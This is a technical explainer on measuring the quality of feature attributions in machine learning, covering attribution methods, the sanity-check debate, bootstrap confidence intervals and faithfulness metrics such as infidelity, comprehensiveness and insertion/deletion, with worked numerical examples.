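# Measuring the quality of feature attributions: faithfulness, stability and confidence intervals

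## What a feature attribution is and what there is to measure

A feature attribution assigns each input of a machine-learning model a number that measures how much that input mattered to one of the model's outputs. If the model analyzes X-rays, the inputs are pixels and the numbers form a heatmap. If it scores loan applications, the inputs are columns such as income and age, and the numbers usually appear as a bar chart. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make complex models understandable, have proposed dozens of ways to compute attributions. Practitioners use attributions to debug models and to check predictions before acting on them.

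Feature attributions can help reveal faults in a model that appears accurate. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on messages outside its training set. For one message, the attribution put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had apparently learned a quirk of the dataset. If the attribution had misdescribed the classifier, the researchers would have looked for a fault it did not have.

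### Two correct answers to one question

A feature attribution explains a model's score f(x) for an input x. A classifier usually offers more than one score to explain. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw score for a class rather than its probability, because lowering the other classes' scores is enough to raise the probability. The attribution is a vector with one number per feature, and an attribution method is a procedure that computes this vector from a model and an input. Many methods also need a reference value, often called a baseline, to represent each feature's absence, such as zero, a black pixel or an average. The choice of baseline is contentious. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, always define an attribution relative to a baseline input.

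The model f(x) = x₁ + 3·x₂ gives the input x = (4, 1) a score of 7. Raising x₁ by one unit raises the score by 1, and raising x₂ by one unit raises it by 3. These rates of change make up the gradient, (1, 3), and by this measure x₂ matters three times as much as x₁. Setting only x₁ to zero lowers the score from 7 to 3, a loss of 4, while setting only x₂ to zero lowers it from 7 to 4, a loss of 3. The contributions measured from a reference of zero are therefore (4, 3), and by this measure x₁ matters more.

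The two vectors rank the features in opposite orders, but both are correct. The gradient describes how a small change to each feature would affect the score, while the contributions describe how much of the present score each feature accounts for. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The gradient shows that the next dollar would return more in the second investment, even though the first contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second only 10,000. The paper misprints the second contribution as 1,000, which is inconsistent with its own total.

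### How the common methods produce their numbers

The gradient is the oldest of these methods for deep networks. In a linear model, the weights show how strongly each feature affects the score, and Simonyan and colleagues reasoned that the gradient does the same for a network near a given image. They took its absolute value at each pixel, which requires a single backward pass through the network. The gradient can miss a feature's contribution where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature has raised the score from 0 to 1.

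Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the feature's own value. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. For the two-feature model the estimate is (4, 3), which is exact because the model is linear and so has the same slope everywhere. The method still gives zero on the flat stretch of the previous example.

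Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with flat ground by looking at the whole route. It moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

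In the flat example the slope is 1 over the first half of the route and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, as it should be. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many variants of the input by switching random subsets of features off, such as by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's score on each variant. It then fits a linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients, giving more weight to variants close to the original. These coefficients are the attribution. If "off" means zero in the two-feature model, a fit that keeps both features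 recovers (4, 3). With a more complicated model, the coefficients depend on which variants are randomly drawn, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this as a separate source of uncertainty.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing joint earnings among players. Let the features enter one at a time in random order, note how much the score changes when feature i enters, and average that change over all possible orders. The average is the feature's Shapley value. In symbols, with N the set of all d features and v(S) the score when only the features in S are present:

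$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in v when feature i is added to the features in S, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before i in a random ordering. In SHAP, v(S) is the model's expected score given the features in S. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's attribution is its weight times its deviation from its mean, which gives (4, 3) again if both means are zero. The exact sum runs over every subset of the other features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about 20 features, so software for general models falls back on random sampling.

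All the methods except the plain gradient agree on the two-feature model because it is linear. They give different attributions once features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with the input (1, 3) and a reference of zero. x₁ is always the smaller number along the straight line from (0, 0) to the input, so integrated gradients assigns it the whole score of 1. Under the Shapley rule, neither feature raises the score until the other is present, so the feature added second gets the whole score. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½.

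| Method | x₁ + 3·x₂ at (4, 1) | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 3) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (4, 3) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (4, 3) | (1, 0) |
| LIME | (4, 3) | depends on sampling and weights |
| Shapley value | (4, 3) | (½, ½) |

### From one input to many

Everything so far concerns a single input, and such attributions are called local. A global attribution averages local ones over many inputs to describe the model's general behaviour. (Ancona and colleagues use the same two words differently, "local" for gradients and "global" for contributions.)

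Analysts average attributions across predictions in two ways. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) follows the common practice of dropping the signs first and taking the mean absolute SHAP value, and the bar charts in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) also show average magnitudes. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) keeps the signs. It attributes the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and the signed averages add up to the part of the model's accuracy that comes from its features.

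Averaging signed contributions and averaging their absolute values can rank features differently, even with only two inputs. In the two-feature model, the contributions are (4, 3) at the input (4, 1) and (−4, 3) at (−4, 1). The signed average is (0, 3), which makes x₁ irrelevant, while the mean absolute value is (4, 3), which makes x₁ the more important feature. Kim and colleagues prove that a feature acting through its square can have a large mean absolute attribution but no overall tendency to push the score up or down.

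### Three questions and no answer key

Faithfulness is whether an attribution matches the model, plausibility is whether it looks right, and stability is whether it would come out the same again. Assessing each one requires different evidence.

Faithfulness depends only on the attribution and the model. If the contribution of x₁ is 4, then setting x₁ to zero should lower the output by 4 points, and anyone with access to the model can check this. Plausibility also depends on a person's expectations. Suppose x₁ is an applicant's income and x₂ the number of earlier loans. A loan officer who expects income to dominate will like (4, 3) and distrust (1, 3), though both are correct, so the officer's reaction is not evidence about f. Stability is how little the attributions change when we repeat the procedure, for example by running LIME again with different random draws or averaging SHAP values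 over a new set of inputs. Stability does not guarantee faithfulness, because a procedure that returned (5, 5) for every model and every input would be perfectly stable.

Of the three, faithfulness is the hardest to assess, because the correct attributions are normally unknown. We can check a classifier's accuracy against labelled test images, but nobody has labelled those images with correct attributions, and nobody can read a network with millions of weights the way one reads x₁ + 3·x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues considered scrambling the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring how far the score drops. They concluded that no experiment they could think of would separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from side effects of the scrambling, such as a network reacting strangely to images unlike any it saw in training.

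They turned to axioms instead, as Lundberg and Lee had, hoping that a few reasonable requirements would leave only one possible method. Lundberg and Lee showed that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution that satisfies three such requirements, but only once someone has defined what a feature's absence means. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, then gives four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a stated class. These results don't settle the dispute over min(x₁, x₂), even though exactly how the function works is known. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other" in that example. Having correct attributions to test against therefore requires both a model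 whose workings are known and a decision about what the numbers should mean. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) supplies both for simple cases, using small hand-built networks that each have a single known behaviour. It notes that for ordinary trained models, the usual metrics give only a rough indication of how methods compare.

### Standard errors, the bootstrap and what "95%" means

The methods for measuring stability are better developed and come from statistics. Suppose an analyst wants a global attribution for x₁ in the two-feature model and has ten inputs, with x₁ values of 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7. With a reference of zero, the contribution of x₁ equals x₁, so the average contribution is 4. Ten other inputs would have given a somewhat different average. The standard error measures how much the average varies between samples, and is defined as the standard deviation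 of the estimate over repeated samples.

The analyst has only one sample, so the bootstrap treats it as a stand-in for the population it came from. The analyst draws ten values at random from the ten, putting each one back after drawing it, so that the 7 may turn up three times and the 1 not at all. The analyst then computes the average and repeats the process a few thousand times. The standard deviation of these averages estimates the standard error, which here is 0.6. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a European Food Safety Authority document, the reasoning is that in many situations resampling the data produces about as much variation as sampling the population again would.

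A simple way to get a 95% confidence interval from the bootstrap is to sort the averages and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%, which leaves a range from about 2.8 to 5.2. The "95%" means that if the analyst repeatedly collected new sets of inputs and built an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals should contain the average contribution over the whole population of inputs. With a sample as small as ten, the bootstrap interval tends to be too narrow, and the true share is closer to 90 in 100.

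The target is a fixed number, so the interval from 2.8 to 5.2 either contains it or does not, and the result does not mean the target has a 95% chance of lying in that range. The interval also does not cover 95% of individual inputs, since only four of the ten values above fall inside it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that people commonly misread intervals as probability statements about the true value, even when they have advanced statistical training. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to such misinterpretations.

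The interval also holds the model fixed, so it leaves out variation from retraining the model. It doesn't measure faithfulness either. If the analyst had averaged gradients instead of contributions, every input would have given exactly 1 for x₁, so the standard error would be zero and the interval would be a single point. But the gradient would still not measure how much of the score x₁ accounts for.

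## Why an explanation that looks right may be wrong

People usually judge a heatmap by eye. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog", the explanation seems right when the heatmap highlights the dog, but people suspect the map or the classifier when it highlights the lawn. These are judgments of plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how convincing an explanation is to humans, whether or not it is faithful to the model.

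An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations to justify a model's decisions. Its output may read well, but nothing guarantees that it describes how the model decided. A faithful explanation can also look implausible. The weight on "Posting" in the atheism classifier looked absurd, but the classifier apparently did depend on that word.

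The difference between a convincing explanation and a faithful one matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case, because an unconvincing one would at least make the judge suspicious.

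### From a sensible heatmap to a claim about the model

The everyday argument for trusting a good-looking heatmap goes like this:

1. The heatmap highlights the object.
2. A person would use the object to recognize the picture.
3. The model is accurate.
4. Therefore, the model uses the object.

The conclusion can be false even if all three premises are true. Accuracy doesn't show which evidence a model uses if the background also predicts the label. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of brain scans in which information outside the tumor, such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice, is enough to predict the tumor's type. A classifier could score well on these scans while using the tumors very little.

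The heatmap may also highlight the object for reasons unrelated to the model. An edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, will outline the dog without any model. A faithful method would produce a similar map if the model used the dog, so the map's appearance is little help in telling a faithful method from an edge detector.

The argument would work if it also assumed that the map is faithful. But a faithful map that highlights the dog is already evidence that the model relies on the dog, so what a person would do and how accurate the model is would no longer matter. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve any human judgment, since people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations wouldn't need them.

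### The model-randomization test

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) proposes a test that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the heatmap. The test replaces the network's weights, which hold what it learned from its training data, with random numbers. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot be explaining what the network learned.

In the main experiment of "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. They computed a heatmap for an image, replaced the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers, and recomputed the heatmap. They then randomized the next block down as well and continued toward the input for 17 stages, until no learned weights remained, a procedure they called cascading randomization. In separate runs they randomized one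 layer at a time and left the others intact. They also tested smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing.

At each stage they compared the new map with the original, both by eye and with three measures:

- Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. The researchers computed it both with the signs of the attributions and on absolute values.
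- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch.
- The third measure correlates histograms of gradients, which summarize the direction of the edges in each map.

Randomizing the network's weights substantially changed the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together, hardly changed either. The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. The maps for one photograph still showed a recognizable bird after several blocks of weights were randomized, and the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high for absolute values, but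 it fell to zero almost immediately when signs were included.

In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorize more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, so a viewer could have mistaken its map for a reasonable explanation.

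"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" explains how the structure of an image network can make a gradient map outline an object even if the network's weights are random. The paper analyzes a network with one small filter, which slides across the image and passes on only positive responses. The gradient at a pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which nearby responses are positive. Across a uniform patch, the pattern of responses is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, which makes the edge visible in the map. The paper warns that a viewer who sees the outline of an object is at risk of confirmation bias.

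### What the test's critics found

The 2018 paper concluded that methods that fail the test are unfit for debugging a model. Later researchers agreed that explanations should depend on the model, but disputed how the test measures this dependence. Some of these critics had a stake in the outcome because they had developed methods that did badly. Their objections are mostly mathematical, however, so others can check them.

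One objection is that the rank correlation of absolute values can hide changes in the attributions, because it ignores signs and counts black pixels that get zero from both models. Take a linear model and a ten-pixel image with eight black pixels and two white ones. With black as the reference value, integrated gradients gives the black pixels zero, whatever the weights are. Suppose the white pixels get 3 and 5 from the trained model and −6 and 2 from the scrambled one. One attribution has changed sign, and their order by size has reversed. The rank correlation of the absolute values is still 0.98 because the eight zeros match, but it drops to 0.11 when the signs are kept.

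Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the researchers behind integrated gradients, raised this problem in *A Note about*, a response to an early workshop version of the test. They observed that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black. When they left those pixels out, randomizing the output layer reduced the correlation to about 0.4. The remaining correlation arose because integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's brightness, and multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers produces a similar correlation, 0.42. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero. They stressed that this did not prove the method trustworthy.

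*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) isolated the effect of this multiplication. Without it, the SSIM between the original and scrambled maps was almost half as high. On a text classifier, integrated gradients changed under scrambling with or without the multiplication. A word's attribution is a sum over the many numbers that represent the word, and positive and negative terms tend to cancel, which removes most traces of the input's structure. The same method can therefore appear to fail on images and pass on text.

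SSIM has a more basic flaw, according to Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. For matching patches of two maps A and B, SSIM multiplies a fraction that compares their average values by a second fraction that measures whether they vary together:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

Here c is a small constant. If the two maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is about zero, so with variances of 1 and c = 0.01, the second fraction is only about 0.005. The test counts low similarity as success, so a method that returned random noise would do extremely well. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they passed.

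Binder and colleagues also objected to scrambling from the top down, because the lower layers keep their learned features until late in the process. If those layers don't respond to a stretch of lake surface, the network can't respond to it either, whatever the weights above them, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after scrambling. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of units is five times as active as another group of the same size. By the paper's theorem, when random weights give the strong group a positive total contribution, the weak group's contribution is larger only about 6% of the time.

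The network's architecture can limit the change further. ResNets have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of a 34-layer ResNet, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. The explanation also barely changed, as it should if the network still does much the same thing.

The test's rankings also disagreed with the results of a blurring experiment. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. LRP, which some of them had helped develop, passes the score backward and divides it among the units in each layer. They acknowledged that blurring is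 an imperfect test too, because it produces unnatural images.

The choice of images also affects the result. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network and a trained one might both respond to it, and similar maps would be correct for both. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) added shapes to such pictures and trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each trained network and produced a different map for an untrained one. Their evidence consists of example maps, which again have to be judged by eye, but the examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation never responds to what a network has learned.

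Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether scrambling affects an explanation at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass. Covert and Lee (2022) similarly argue in *Evaluating XAI*, lecture slides from the University of Washington, that a method should pass the test, but that many do and passing is weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

### Revised versions and current use

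Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed two replacements. Smooth MPRT (MPRT stands for model parameter randomization test) averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. Gradient-based methods did worse on it than on the original test, which suggests that noise had inflated their earlier results. Efficient MPRT scrambles the whole network at once and avoids comparing maps. It sorts the attribution values into bins, measures how evenly they spread across the bins (their entropy, ξ), and computes the relative rise from the original map e to the scrambled one ê:

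$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Efficient MPRT scores an explanation by the relative rise in its entropy, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 scores 0.25, and higher scores are better. It ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, the opposite of the 2018 result. But the binning ignores where the values lie in the image, so a heatmap that moved from the dog to the lawn while keeping the same set of values would score zero.

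Hedström and colleagues also measured how consistently each version of the test behaved under small and large disturbances, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the new versions scored highest in all 16 combinations of task and attribution methods, but the best score was only 0.74. Every attribution method they tested changed to some degree when they scrambled the network, so all of them passed by the yes-or-no standard.

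Researchers still disagree about how to read the scores. Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, applied all three versions of MPRT to 90 training snapshots of three kinds of image network. Grad-CAM scored at or near zero throughout. Low scores are supposed to be good on the original and smooth versions, but the researchers concluded that the metrics do not suit Grad-CAM. They also treated low scores as good on Efficient MPRT, where Hedström and colleagues treat high scores as good.

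Other recent papers vary in how much they account for this criticism. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the cascading test but omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) supports its own check by observing that the heatmaps change visibly.

### Overlap with regions that people mark

Researchers also commonly compare heatmaps with regions that people have outlined, such as a tumor on a scan. The pointing game checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside the outline. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside it, so a uniform map would score the fraction of the image that the region covers.

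These measures are more precise than a glance at the map, but they still measure plausibility. The outline marks what a person considers relevant, and Jacovi and Goldberg exclude such labels from tests of faithfulness because they bring in human assumptions about what the model should do. Covert and Lee add that overlap depends on both the model and the explanation. A low score may come from a faithful map of a model that uses the background, or of a model that has found a legitimate signal the annotators did not know about.

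This ambiguity is harder to ignore now that some researchers train models to produce more consistent heatmaps. Akter and colleagues studied one such technique, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC). During training, CGC crops or flips each image and penalizes the network if its Grad-CAM map does not change in the same way. CGC does not use tumor outlines.

The study covered 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients with three types of tumor. Akter and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet with and without CGC on the same five data splits, keeping all of a patient's scans in the same part of each split. They measured how much the attributions overlapped with radiologists' outlines and ran three perturbation tests: insertion, deletion and iterative removal of features (IROF). The insertion and deletion scores summarize the model's output as pixels are restored or removed in order of attributed importance.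 IROF removes whole regions instead.

| Measure | Without CGC | With CGC | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | higher |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% | higher |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% | higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| IROF | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

Overlap rose on both measures and for all three tumor types. Among the perturbation scores, insertion improved, deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. For meningiomas, one of the three types, insertion instead fell from 0.96 to 0.90 and deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41. The overall differences of 0.05 are smaller than the typical variation between the five splits, and there was only one random seed. The study therefore gives no good evidence that CGC made the explanations more or less faithful.

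The gain in overlap is hard to interpret because CGC changes the network as well as the heatmaps. The network may have started to rely more on the tumor, or the heatmaps may only have become more concentrated there. The perturbation scores do not show which happened, because they measure whether a map's highly ranked pixels affect the prediction, regardless of where those pixels are. A model that relied on the skull could score well with a map of the skull. For pituitary tumors, accuracy was above 94% with either kind of training, but the heatmap's highest pixel fell inside the tumor less than 13% of the time. Either the models were using other evidence, or the heatmaps did not accurately show what they were using.

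Gains in overlap can also depend on the attribution method. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* reports pointing-game scores for CGC on a large image model trained on ImageNet. CGC raised the score from 49% to 56% with heatmaps from Grad-ECLIP, but lowered it from 83% to 80% with heatmaps from another method, LIMA.

### When plausibility and overlap are the right measures

Plausibility still matters, because even a faithful explanation is of little use if nobody can understand it. For some purposes, overlap measures what users need. Covert and Lee point out that overlap tests the model and the explanation together, but this isn't a problem if a hospital wants heatmaps that direct doctors to suspicious regions, since the doctors will be using both.

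An explanation can be proven to help users and still be unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the explanation looked sensible, and would make better decisions as a result. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

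Overlap between a heatmap and a marked region can be a fair test of faithfulness if independent evidence shows that the model uses that region. Yona and Greenfeld's two networks nearly meet this condition, because neither could have reached 99% accuracy without using its own object, the digit for one and the added shape for the other. Heatmaps that highlighted the digit for both networks would be wrong for the network that relies on the shape, even if they looked sensible.

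## Faithfulness: what an attribution claims and how each claim is scored

Testing an attribution for faithfulness requires deciding what its numbers mean. Take the contributions (4, 3) for the model x₁ + 3·x₂ at the input (4, 1). A reader could take them to mean that setting x₁ to zero will lower the score by 4 points, that x₁ ranks above x₂, or only that the model relied on x₁. Each reading needs a different test, and an attribution can pass one test but fail another.

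Most proposed metrics test one of three claims: that the attributions predict how the model's score changes, that removing the highest-ranked features lowers the score, or that those features alone are enough to keep it high.

### Predicting how the score changes

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a metric called infidelity. Whoever runs the test chooses a distribution of changes I to subtract from the input, such as changes that set one random feature to zero. Multiplying each entry of I by the matching attribution and adding up the products gives a predicted fall in the score. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted fall and the actual one:

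$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

An infidelity of zero means that every prediction was exact.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measured faithfulness with a correlation instead. They set random subsets S of a fixed size n to reference values and compared the fall in the score with the sum of the attributions in S:

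$$\mathrm{corr}_{|S| = n}\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

Here x∖S is the input after the replacement, and the best possible score is 1. Sensitivity-n, an earlier metric from Ancona and colleagues, is the same correlation but uses zero as the reference value.

The correlation ignores scale. With subsets of a fixed size, the attributions (4, 3), (8, 6) and (104, 103) all score the same, because doubling every attribution or adding 100 to each one does not affect a correlation. Their infidelity scores would differ. A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, describes further variants. Only some of them multiply the attributions by the size of the change, and this choice can reverse a result.

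### A reversal caused by units

Suppose the test deletes one feature at a time from the two-feature model by setting it to zero, and each deletion is equally likely. Deleting x₁ is the change I = (4, 0), which lowers the score by 4. Deleting x₂ is the change I = (0, 1), which lowers it by 3.

| | Gradient (1, 3) | Contributions (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted fall for x₁ (actual fall 4) | 1 × 4 = 4 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
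| Predicted fall for x₂ (actual fall 3) | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0 | 72 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | −1 | +1 |

The 72 is the mean of (16 − 4)² and (3 − 3)². The gradient has a perfect infidelity score but the worst possible faithfulness correlation, while the contributions have a perfect faithfulness correlation but a very poor infidelity score.

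The cause is a mismatch of units. The gradient gives the effect per unit of change, so it must be multiplied by the distance the feature moves to predict the effect of a deletion, and the infidelity formula does this. The contributions already include that distance, so multiplying by it again produces the absurd prediction that a model with a score of 7 will lose 16 points. The correlation formula leaves the distance out, which suits the contributions but treats the gradient's 1 and 3 as if they were effects of removal.

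Yeh and colleagues knew of this difference and recommended comparing the two types of attribution separately. To test contributions, one can predict the fall by summing the deleted features' attributions. The contributions then have an infidelity of 0 and the gradient has 4.5, the mean of (1 − 4)² and (3 − 3)². Alternatively, one can divide each contribution by the distance its feature moved, which turns (4, 3) into (4/4, 3/1) = (1, 3), the gradient. For a linear model with a known input and reference, the two vectors contain the same information, so neither metric's scores are evidence of a fault in either vector.

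With only two deletions, a correlation has to be +1 or −1, which makes the example look more extreme than it is. If the model also had a term 2·x₃, with x₃ = 1, the gradient's correlation would be −0.5. The reversal would remain, because the contributions would still have a perfect correlation but an infidelity of 48, compared with 0 for the gradient.

The choice of input changes also determines which attribution has the lowest infidelity. Yeh and colleagues worked out the best attribution for several choices. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, it is the gradient. If each change sets one feature to zero, the best attribution, multiplied by the input, equals the drop in the model's output from deleting each feature alone. If the changes set random groups of features to zero with a particular set of weights, the same multiplication gives the Shapley values.

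This bears on the dispute over min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), where integrated gradients gives (1, 0) and the Shapley value gives (½, ½). Deleting either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the test deletes one feature at a time and uses the sum of the deleted features' attributions to predict the drop, the Shapley values have an infidelity of ¼ and integrated gradients has ½. The vector (1, 1) would have an infidelity of 0, the best possible value. But if the test deletes both features at once, (1, 1) predicts a drop of 2, while the other two vectors correctly predict a drop of 1.

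### Removing the named features, or keeping only those

Many users of an attribution only look at its top few features. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two metrics for explanations that consist of a set of words R:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_R)$$

The score f is the probability of the class the model originally predicted, x∖R is the text without the words in R, and x_R is those words alone. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing words the prediction depends on ought to lower that probability. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, because the words in R ought to support the prediction without the rest of the text. Either score is negative if the shortened text gives the class a higher probability than the full text does.

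An attribution gives a number to every word, so the tester must choose how many of the top words to put in R. DeYoung and colleagues used the average length of the passages people had marked in each dataset. They also reported averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, which avoids relying on a single cut-off.

The averaging came from work on images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, ranked small square regions of an image by attribution and replaced them with random pixels, starting from the top. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall in the score:

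$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

They then averaged this over all the images. A high AOPC means that the score fell early.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used areas under curves instead. Their deletion metric plots the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed, in order of importance, and a small area is better. Their insertion metric restores pixels to a blurred copy of the image in the same order, and a large area is better. In the two-feature model, removing x₁ first gives scores of 7, 3 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives a deletion area of ½ × (7 + 3)/2 + ½ × (3 + 0)/2 = 3.25. The contributions put x₁ first and the gradient puts x₂ first, with these results:

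| Metric | x₁ first (contributions) | x₂ first (gradient) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness of the top feature | 7 − 3 = 4 | 7 − 4 = 3 | higher |
| AOPC | (0 + 4 + 7)/3 = 3.67 | (0 + 3 + 7)/3 = 3.33 | higher |
| Deletion | 3.25 | 3.75 | lower |
| Sufficiency of the top feature | 7 − 4 = 3 | 7 − 3 = 4 | lower |
| Insertion | 3.75 | 3.25 | higher |

The contributions score best in every row, which is expected because every test sets features to zero. But these metrics use only the order of the features, so the attribution (400, 1) would score as well as (4, 3), even though it is a very poor prediction of score changes.

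Ranking metrics that change features by equal amounts can also favour the gradient. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) counts how often changing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one by the same magnitude. The gradient passes this test on the two-feature model, but the contributions fail it.

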